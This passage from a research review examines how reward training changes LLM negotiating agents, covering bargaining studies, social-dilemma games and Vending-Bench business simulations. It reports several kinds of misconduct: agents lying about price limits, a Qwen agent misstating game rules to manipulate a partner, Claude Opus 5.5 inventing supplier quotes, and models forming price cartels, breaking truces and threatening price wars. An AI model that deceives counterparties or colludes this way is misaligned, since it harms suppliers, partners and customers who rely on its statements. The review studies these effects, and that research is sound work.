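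Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the reward pushed the models towards agreement. It had four parts: up to 1 for the model's share of the surplus, and up to 0.5 each for readable messages, working tool calls and consistent offers. The surplus part was zero if the model walked away or accepted a deal that broke its own limit, so closing a deal could raise that part but never lower it.

This explanation fits the 14B seller well. After imitation, it was failing to close half its worthwhile deals. Accepting less per deal let it close nearly all of them and raised its share of the available surplus from 29% to 40%. That share fell in the other three rows, by more than half for the 8B buyer. An agent trained only for surplus would have had no reason to accept less per deal in those three cases.

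The consistency part of the reward may explain some of the rest. It subtracted 0.25 if a model accepted a worse offer than one it had already rejected. A seller that refuses an offer worth 40% of the surplus and later settles for 35% loses 0.05 in surplus reward and another 0.25 for inconsistency. A seller that accepts the first offer avoids that risk. The team did not train a model without this part, so its effect is unknown.

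There is also some doubt about whether reinforcement learning started from the imitation models the study tested. The study describes early steps in which successful negotiations were rare and over 30% broke a limit, but the tested imitation models closed between 41% and 86% of worthwhile deals and broke their limits in about 1% of negotiations or fewer. A KL penalty should also have kept the models close to their imitation stage, yet most results returned almost exactly to their levels before any training. The study is good evidence that imitation can make a model tougher, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does to an already tough model.

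How the reward treated price limits had a clearer effect. When no worthwhile deal existed, the untrained 8B seller sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Against o3-mini, the rate reached 6.5%. The reward for such a sale was no lower than for walking away. Liu and colleagues penalized their buyer a full point for exceeding its budget, and the buyer almost stopped overspending. The 14B seller rarely sold at a loss at any stage, so a more capable model may need a smaller penalty.

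### A small model trained on six kinds of negotiation

Microsoft researchers got tougher bargaining from a smaller model. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a chat model with 4 billion parameters separately for each of six settings:

- Craigslist and Marketplace are both about a single price.
- Deal-or-No-Deal is the item-division game from the 2017 experiment. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.
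- Job Interview covers five terms of an employment contract.
- In Calendar, an agent arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times.

The model received one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation. In the price games, the reward was its share of the range between two prices. The division games and Job Interview used a curve centred on a fair and efficient agreement, so winning the last few points from the other side added relatively little to the reward. For example, if the fair agreement was worth 0.6 to the model, improving its result from 0.5 to 0.6 raised the reward by about 0.15, while improving it from 0.9 to 1 raised the reward by about 0.08.

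Training changed the Craigslist buyer most visibly. Hua and colleagues measure its offers relative to its target price and the listing price. The table converts the average offers into dollars for an item listed at $275 when the buyer's target is $209.

| Stage | Openings below target | First offer | Second offer | Fourth offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | $212 | $232 | $239 |
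| After imitation | 71% | $129 | $189 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | $111 | $161 | $210 |

In one negotiation over an item with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused to pay $250, and bought the item for $190.

Most of the rise from 3% to 78% came from imitation. Reinforcement learning alone had failed on Craigslist because the untrained model almost never opened low, so the reward had little to reinforce. After imitation taught the model to open low, reinforcement learning lowered its openings further and slowed its later concessions. Imitation also stopped the buyer from revealing its target, which it had mentioned in 53% of its messages. The buyer began to cite market prices instead, some of which it invented.

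In Marketplace, the buyer's average opening offer fell during training from 96% of its limit to 36%. Its share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero, rose from 17% to 84%. Without this training, GPT-4.1 took 80% of the surplus in the same game and GPT-5.5 took 98.5%. Leading models had left far more to the seller in Liu and colleagues' game, so a low surplus share there may reflect the opponent and the rules as much as the buyer.

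The Calendar agent learned to agree less often. The worst available time earned no more than having no meeting, so the agent had no reason to accept it. A version trained only on Marketplace scheduled a meeting in 92% of games but earned nothing in 63% of all games. After Calendar training, the agent scheduled a meeting in 74% of games and got its best available time in 38%, up from 16%.

In Deal-or-No-Deal, by contrast, only 0.5% of negotiations failed after reinforcement learning, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation. The reinforcement-learning agent was better at making a counteroffer after a refusal, which the 2017 agents did poorly. Hua and colleagues did not test their agent with people.

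Bargaining became tougher without becoming less courteous. The proportion of courteous messages rose from 16% to 59% in CaSiNo and stayed at about half in Craigslist. Phrases such as "final offer" became more common in both games, and the proportion of Craigslist messages containing them rose from 3% to 23%. The reward did not measure courtesy. Courtesy may have helped to close good deals, or it may have been a side effect of training.

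The trained models also wrote less per turn in total, even though their messages to the other side grew longer, so their private reasoning shrank. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had lengthened DeepSeek's private reasoning, so how reward affects the amount of reasoning evidently depends on the task.

### Transfer from one game to another

Hua and colleagues tested each trained version on all six games. The table gives the change from the untrained model's score, in points out of 100.

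| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +7 | +2 | −4 | 0 | +7 | −2 |
| CaSiNo | +1 | +3 | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Craigslist | −2 | +2 | +27 | −3 | −4 | +32 |
| Job Interview | +3 | +4 | +1 | +12 | +7 | −1 |
| Calendar | +2 | 0 | −15 | −17 | +24 | 0 |
| Marketplace | −3 | −1 | +18 | −11 | −3 | +66 |

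Repeated tests of the same version often differed by one or two points, so the small changes are weak evidence of a real effect. The only large gains on games other than the one used for training were between Craigslist and Marketplace, the two games about price. Training on Craigslist had the best average effect on other games, but only because of Marketplace. Its average effect on the remaining four games was slightly negative.

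Training on one game could also make an agent worse at another. The Marketplace buyer became worse at Job Interview, where a good result depends on giving up less important terms to win more important ones. Learning to hold out on a single price is evidently different from learning to trade across several terms. Training on Calendar worsened performance on both Craigslist and Job Interview, but the study does not establish why.

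The order of training also mattered. When the team trained one model on all six games in sequence, an order based on this table gave an average score of 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be harmful. Two developers could therefore use the same games and rewards and still produce different negotiators.

In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues asked the untrained model to write down what its counterpart wanted and how it would respond to the next move, which lowered the model's average score across four games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model to imitate GPT-5.2's examples of the same exercise raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for imitating ordinary play. Trained versions that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately tended to score higher, but correctly identifying its preferences had little connection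 with results. This suggests that predicting actions helps more than knowing preferences, and it fits the car negotiations in which Cosentino and colleagues' agents knew the other side's priorities but failed to use them to their advantage.

### Sellers with a penalty for failing to agree

In the Microsoft price games, failing to reach a deal earned zero. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) penalized it in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. They trained Google's Gemma 4 models, in four sizes, to act as sellers negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A completed contract earned between 0 for the seller's worst possible terms and 1 for its best, with small deductions for badly formatted messages and long negotiations. Failing to agree earned −0.3, so even the worst contract was better than none.

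The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each seller then faced two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in 1,152 negotiations. Each failure counts as −0.3 in the scores below. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights.

| Seller size (parameters) | Untrained score | Shared learning rate | Tripled learning rate | Deal rate, untrained → shared rate |
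|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 | 93.9% → 90.9% |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 | 100% → 99.8% |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 | 100% → 100% |

At the shared learning rate, the gain grew with size, from +0.001 for the smallest seller, whose behaviour barely changed in training, to +0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate gave the 4.5-billion-parameter seller the largest gain of all, +0.089, so the results at the shared rate don't show that only larger models can learn to negotiate by this method. The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences, because the two smaller models have a different design and the larger ones used more computation. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and did not fit a scaling law.

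Three of the four sellers were already closing almost every deal, so training could improve little besides the terms. The larger ones learned to begin with long lists of demands. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its opening message in 2% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in 77%, and the largest seller in nearly all. The lists averaged more than six terms and would have earned the seller about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged. The final contracts earned about 0.13 less, so these sellers also opened high and then conceded. The opening lists can't explain every gain, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained most and opened with terms in only 21% of negotiations.

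Most of the improvement for the two larger sellers came from terms on which the two sides wanted opposite things, such as price. The buyers' losses equalled about nine-tenths of these sellers' gains at the shared rate and about half at the tripled rate, where the combined value of the contracts rose. A small change in training settings therefore altered how much of the sellers' gain came at the buyers' expense.

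### A gain against one family of buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller at ten times the shared rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, more than at the tripled rate, but the gain came entirely from one of the two test buyers. The seller gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as the training buyers. Its loss of 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5 was too small to distinguish from zero.

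This seller had learned to refuse concessions, and its deal rate fell from 94% to 88%. In the negotiations that failed, it made another counteroffer 95% of the time, repeating much the same message. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and most included a stray fragment of code. The experiment used only one test buyer from each family, so the difference could have come from the family or from those two particular models.

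By the study's KL measure, the largest seller moved further from its starting model at the tripled rate, yet it did equally well against both buyers. A large move therefore did not by itself signal this problem, and measuring that move is a poor substitute for testing a model with unfamiliar partners.

To test whether the training carried over to new subject matter, the team excluded one type of negotiation, the sale of a used car, from training. Only two of the eight trained versions showed a gain on it that was distinguishable from zero. The test used just 128 negotiations per version, so it could easily have missed gains as small as those in the main experiment.

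### Comparing the rewards

The table compares the rewards by their score for failure, their penalty for breaking a limit, and what the agents had learned by the end of reinforcement learning.

| Study and role | Value of no deal | Penalty for breaking a limit | Training partner | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, buyer | 0 | −1 | Fixed copy of the starting model | Low openings, small concessions, almost no breaches |
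| Bergemann and colleagues, either role | 0 for surplus | None beyond losing the surplus reward | GPT-4.1 | More deals, smaller shares, breaches by the 8B seller |
| Hua and colleagues, Marketplace buyer | 0 | None beyond losing the surplus reward | Not named | Low openings, limit kept private |
| Hua and colleagues, Calendar agent | 0 | No limit, but the worst time also earns 0 | Not named | Fewer meetings at better times |
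| Tabacof and Joglekar, seller | −0.3 | No limit, and the worst contract earns 0 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Nearly every deal closed on better terms |

The reward for failing to reach a deal affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a seller can accept a deal worth 0.4 now or hold out for one worth 0.6. If failure earns 0, holding out is better on average when it succeeds more than 67% of the time. If failure earns −0.3, it must succeed more than 78% of the time. The penalty should discourage hard bargaining that risks the deal, and most of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers did keep closing nearly every deal, though the seller trained at ten times the shared rate was an exception.

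The reward for failing to reach a deal does not by itself predict whether training makes a model tougher. Liu and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues both gave no surplus reward for failure, yet training made the former's agents tougher and the latter's softer. Liu and colleagues started with a chat model that conceded too much, while Bergemann and colleagues started with models that had just learned to hold out. A reward for profit favours tougher offers when a model gives away most of the surplus, but it can favour softer ones when the model loses half its worthwhile deals, as the 14B seller did.

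The training partner also matters. Liu and colleagues' buyer did worse against GPT-5.4, and the fastest-trained Gemma seller gained nothing against Claude Sonnet 5.

For forecasting, the reward and the training partners therefore matter as much as whether a developer used reinforcement learning. A developer might reward a shopping agent only for completing a purchase within its budget. With a budget of $56, paying $30 and paying $56 would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to haggle. If haggling sometimes lost the sale, training would teach the agent to pay the asking price whenever it was within budget. That agent would have had as much outcome-based training as Liu and colleagues' buyer but would bargain like the most accommodating chat model.

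## Honesty and joint gains after training on profit

The bargaining experiments so far rewarded agents for prices, terms and format, but not for truthfulness. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer invented some of the market prices it cited, much as the 2017 agents feigned interest in items worth nothing to them. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty directly in *Used Car Salesbots?*, first in untrained models and then in a small model that they trained on its own profit.

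### Knowing the other side's limit

The agents bargained over ten cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was a random price between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a worthwhile deal always existed. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

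The agents bargained under four information conditions: both knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

GPT-5.2 read each conversation, knowing both sides' limits, and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 a misleading claim, 2 withholding information without misleading, 3 being fairly open, and 4 helping the other side even when this hurts the agent. For credulity, 0 means dismissing everything the other side says, and 4 means trusting it against the agent's own interest.

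Each of five untrained models negotiated with a copy of itself 80 times in every condition. Failed negotiations count as zero in the shares below, but at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal.

| Model | Long reasoning | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
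| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 52% | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 56% | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 53% | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 50% | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 56% | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

All five models misled their counterparts when they had better information than the other side. Some also lied when neither side had better information. In one such negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread elsewhere for $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf at that price.

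The two models without long reasoning scored slightly lower for honesty than the other three, but both come from Anthropic, so the difference could be due to the developer. This difference is also small compared with how far all five models scored below the neutral score of 2. GPT-5.2 judged its own conversations as well as its rivals', which is another reason to be cautious about the ranking.

The division of the surplus was more surprising, because the uninformed side did better in every model. In theory, a seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.60 should hold out for a price close to that, and the uncertain buyer should eventually settle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side gave ground to an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side. The informed side's false claims about its own limit weren't credible enough to move the price, while the opening offer contained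 no claim to dispute.

The same pattern would appear if each agent opened at the best price the other side could possibly accept and the two then met halfway. With typical limits of $1.65 and $2.55 for the rice, an informed seller opens at $2.55, the most the buyer can pay. The uninformed buyer opens at $1.20, the lowest limit the seller might have. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75% of the surplus. If both sides know the limits, or neither does, the rule gives $2.10 and an even split. The team did not test this rule. It fits the two Claude models better than the three reasoning models. The uninformed side averaged about 68% of the surplus with the Claude models and 63% with the reasoning models. When neither side was informed, the Claude models split the surplus almost evenly, but sellers took 56% with GPT-5.5 and 60% with Qwen3.5-9B. If the rule is roughly right, better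 information hurt the agents by making their opening offers less ambitious.

Lying may help agents more in other settings. In the completed multi-issue deals that Zhu and colleagues studied, an agent's share of the surplus was about 3 percentage points higher for each additional lie per message it told relative to the other side. This is only a correlation, and agents that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

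### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning disabled to save computation. They trained one version as a buyer and another as a seller, each against a fixed, untrained opponent. The trained side knew both sides' limits. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed, and a weak KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from its starting behaviour. The team ran each experiment with both GRPO and CISPO, a related algorithm that limits the size of updates differently.

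The team compared trained and untrained versions on the same products with the same limits. The table shows the changes in the condition that matched training. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus, and failed negotiations count as zero in the total gain.

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour | Change in its total gain | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
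| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers would on average have done better to buy elsewhere. This is a sign of exploitation, but the result also depended on a weak opponent. The price was the midpoint of the two offers and could never exceed the buyer's bid, so these buyers must have bid above their limits. Untrained Qwen3-30B buyers often made the same mistake in Liu and colleagues' price negotiations.

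The CISPO seller was the least honest of the four and gained the least. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller, and the lost deals offset much of its gain from higher prices.

Another comparison suggests that a buyer can learn to make more profit without becoming as dishonest. During training, the team replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. When it trained the CISPO buyer without this step, the price still moved by 0.40 in the buyer's favour, but honesty fell by only 0.18, half as much as with ranking. The GRPO buyer's honesty still fell by 0.30.

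Training changed the agents' offers much more than their language. In one published example, a buyer could pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt and a seller would accept $4.52. Before training, the seller asked for $5.50 and the two traded at $5.84. After one version of the training, in which the model played both roles, the seller asked for $7.00 and the price was $6.50, above the buyer's limit. The seller opened with much the same polite remark about a fair price before and after training. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, attributed their buyer's late progress to sophisticated persuasion.

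In this example, the judge gave the salt seller an honesty score of 2 before training and 0 afterwards, although neither opening message mentioned a limit. Either a later message contained a lie, or the judge treated an extreme price described as fair as dishonest. If judges often did the latter, part of the fall in honesty scores reflects the change in price rather than more lying.

There is a similar problem with the scores of the untrained sellers, which were about 0.1 lower for honesty in some conditions when they faced trained buyers. The sellers may have behaved differently against tougher opponents, or the judge may have rated everyone more harshly in a tougher conversation. The trained agents' scores fell by much more than 0.1, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole change.

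Agents that learned to mislead did not always become more suspicious. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous and trained sellers became much less so.

These results are evidence of how reward directly affects one small model that answers without long reasoning. A reasoning model might learn more elaborate lies or find offers that are profitable without lying. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

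El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related but much smaller effect in advertising. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write pairs of sales pitches for real products, let simulated customers choose between them, and trained each model to imitate the winning pitches. One version of the training also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. The share of pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% for Qwen, and from 2.3% to as much as 2.6% for Llama.

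Llama's pitches sold better after training, and real people preferred them to the originals 56% of the time. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more than Llama's, but its pitches were hardly more successful with the simulated customers, so the extra falsehoods did not clearly increase sales.

### Self-play and lost deals

In a third experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B model to play both roles against itself. Each reward covers only the role the model played in that negotiation, so the model can learn to be aggressive in both roles instead of settling on an even split, even though anything it gains as a seller it loses as a buyer.

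The trained model became more effective as a seller than as a buyer. When trained copies bargained with each other, the price moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, by up to 0.23 of the surplus. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

The trained copies also closed fewer deals. In one condition, the two sides' combined gain fell from 90% to 83% of the available surplus. The largest loss in the joint-training experiment, 14% of the surplus, occurred when the trained model sold to an untrained buyer.

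The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not explain these failures, because both sides could be sure that a worthwhile deal existed. Both could have accepted $2.10 for the rice in every negotiation, whatever their limits, and they could have worked this out from the published ranges. The agents found a more profitable way to sell through self-play, but they did not find this price.

### Greedy play in social dilemmas

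Self-play had a stronger effect on cooperation in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). The team used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three repeated games, rewarding each agent for its own score. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt called the two choices A and B to hide the name of the game, every model at first earned more than it would have by always defecting, then drifted towards constant defection.

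The game closest to bargaining was Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. Neither agent knows its own value until it learns the other's hand. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If the demands total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

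The two agents earn the most together when all ten coins go to whoever values them more. That agent earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, but because the roles vary, each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins. One earns 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5.

Agents trained on their own scores averaged 27.5. They told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins, so a greedy agent can be honest. Lying would have gained them nothing against a partner that demands everything regardless of what it is told.

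Reward training produced greedy but truthful agents with one partner, but it led to deception with a partner that was easier to influence. The team trained a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model set to low effort. The Qwen agent learned to misstate the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and to ask its partner to demand less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its score fell as the Qwen agent's rose.

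### Rewards for joint results and for reciprocity

One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' scores. In Trust-and-Split, this raised the average score from 27.5 to 49.9, almost the maximum. But agents trained this way cooperated with everyone, including agents trained only on their own scores. The table gives average points per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
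|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment is a training method that takes into account how a partner is likely to respond to the agent's actions. It adds a second term to the advantage that GRPO uses:

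adjusted advantage = own advantage + β × (own advantages in earlier rounds) × (partner's advantage)

Older rounds count for less, and β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose that β is 1 and that giving up coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and their total is +1, the adjusted advantage is −1 + (1 × 2) = +1, so training encourages the gift. If they went badly and the total is −1, the adjusted advantage is −1 + (−1 × 2) = −3, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous after good treatment and to retaliate after bad treatment.

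Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones. A new agent trained only on its own score against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because that earned more. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

The method is not dependable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a company is unlikely to have when the partner belongs to a competitor.

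Accounting for a partner's learning can also make an agent more exploitative. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With ordinary reward training, both learned to defect and earned 1 point per round. In another version, one agent kept its weights fixed while its partner went through several updates, then learned from the combined result, so its training could reflect how its own play changed what the partner learned. This agent learned to defect while its partner kept cooperating, and they averaged 3.96 and 0.10 points per round, respectively.

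The same method produced cooperation when the payoffs favoured it. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting together but can play safe alone, it raised both players' average score from 1.30 to 3.96. It also produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma after the team changed the first agent's reward so that mutual cooperation gave that agent its highest reward. When the team instead rewarded that agent for the sum of both scores, it cooperated while its partner defected, much like the joint-reward agents in Trust-and-Split. The model chose its moves with single tokens and exchanged no messages, so these results provide little evidence about persuasion.

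Ordinary rewards can be enough to produce cooperation if the training partners vary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without knowing which it faced. These agents learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only with other learners, or knew who their partner was, learned to defect.

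Weis and colleagues trace cooperation to training with varied partners, which teaches an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. Other agents can exploit this adaptability by sometimes defecting while still making cooperation the agent's best response. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and training reinforces the result.

It isn't clear that this would happen with language models. Piche and colleagues had their agents play earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one, but every run without the reciprocity term still ended in greedy play. Old copies of one agent may be too similar to provide the variety that Weis and colleagues' random strategies did.

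### Training on a penalty for misleading

Reinforcement learning can also reward honesty directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a conversation moved a listener's beliefs away from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage. If a buyer's estimate of the chance that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, the error grows from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure adds up such changes over all the relevant facts, divides by the number of messages from the speaker, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs.

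This measure can detect misleading omissions because it doesn't depend on whether any single sentence is false. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of 60 conversations, which was higher than for any of the four other measures the team tried.

Chat models were not consistently more honest than base models. In a task to persuade a buyer to visit a house, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.67 for misleading the buyer, while its base model scored 0.20. In a nutrition advice task, the chat version misled less, scoring 0.33 compared with the base model's 0.52.

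The team then trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on the house task, using several methods. The task reward measures success at the seller's goal.

| Model or training | Task reward | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misleading | 0.40 | 0.11 |

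Reinforcement learning against misleading cut the misleading score by 78% compared with the chat version, or by about 74% compared with the base model it started from. Together with the results from the profit-trained Qwen agents, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more or less honest, depending on the reward. The house experiment alone does not show that rewarding success makes a model less honest. Training only on task reward barely changed the misleading score, but it also failed to improve the task reward, so the model had not learned a more successful way to sell.

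Greater honesty came with a task reward about a quarter lower than the chat version's, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in performance as insignificant. Imitating filtered conversations reduced misleading behavior by less and kept the task reward at 0.52. Some loss is probably unavoidable when the goal is to get buyers to visit a house, because a buyer who learns that it has no garage may sensibly decide not to go.

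## Agents on long tasks and in markets

The trained negotiators described so far only had to reach a deal within a few rounds. A company's purchasing agent bargains as part of a longer task, in which it also has to find suppliers, track their prices, and work for months under the terms it accepted. Some of the closest evidence on such agents comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI models run small businesses, both simulated and real.

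### A simulated year in business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The model searches for wholesalers, orders by email, restocks the machine from storage, sets prices and handles refund requests. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

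Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries run late and trusted suppliers go out of business. According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and buy cheaply, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. The score is the final bank balance, which doesn't show how a model and a supplier divided the surplus, so the test can't settle whether newer models still reach near-even splits. The messages are still useful because they record the tactics that models use when nobody has told them how to bargain.

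Earlier agents that ran businesses were easy to exploit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees talked a Claude model running a shop in the company's office into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much in Vending-Bench 2, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It paid one supplier before it had an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Although GPT-5.1 can reason before it answers, this newer style of training had not been enough to make it wary. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was sending competitors to expensive suppliers and selling them chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they ran short.

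### Invented quotes

All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and presented the results as the actual prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

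These cases meet a stricter test of exploitation than a high surplus share does, because the soda supplier relied on a false statement and gave up money because of it. They also resemble the behavior of Hua and colleagues' small Craigslist buyer after training on price. But that buyer had learned from its own bargaining results, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 5.5 had such training.

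A model could earn a high score without lying. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The prices that the older GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were also accurate. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

### Price agreements and broken promises

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. In the July 2026 games, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew their rivals were also AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to a management address, but every message got an acknowledgement and no action.

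GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement. Bottled drinks cost $1.50 to buy, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the lower price. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for matching its price.

Suppose three machines agree to charge $2.15 for bottles that cost them $1.50, and each sells ten a day for a profit of $6.50. A machine that drops its price to $2.14 and takes all thirty sales earns $19.20 that day. If the others match its price the next day, all three earn $6.40 a day from then on. The machine that broke the agreement gains $12.70 once and then loses ten cents a day, unless its price cut sets off a price war. A payoff-driven agent that expected no worse retaliation would make the promise and break it.

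TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the games, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These are counts, not rates, and Opus 5 may have had more promises to break because it proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. Still, agents broke promises that their partners had relied on, which is a clear case of exploitation that the earlier cooperation games lacked. Customers are also affected, because an agreement to keep prices up takes money from them and breaking it lowers prices. An agent that kept every such promise would therefore have been more reliable for its partners but worse for its customers.

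Opus 5 also bought in bulk and acted as a supplier to its competitors. It offered them wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

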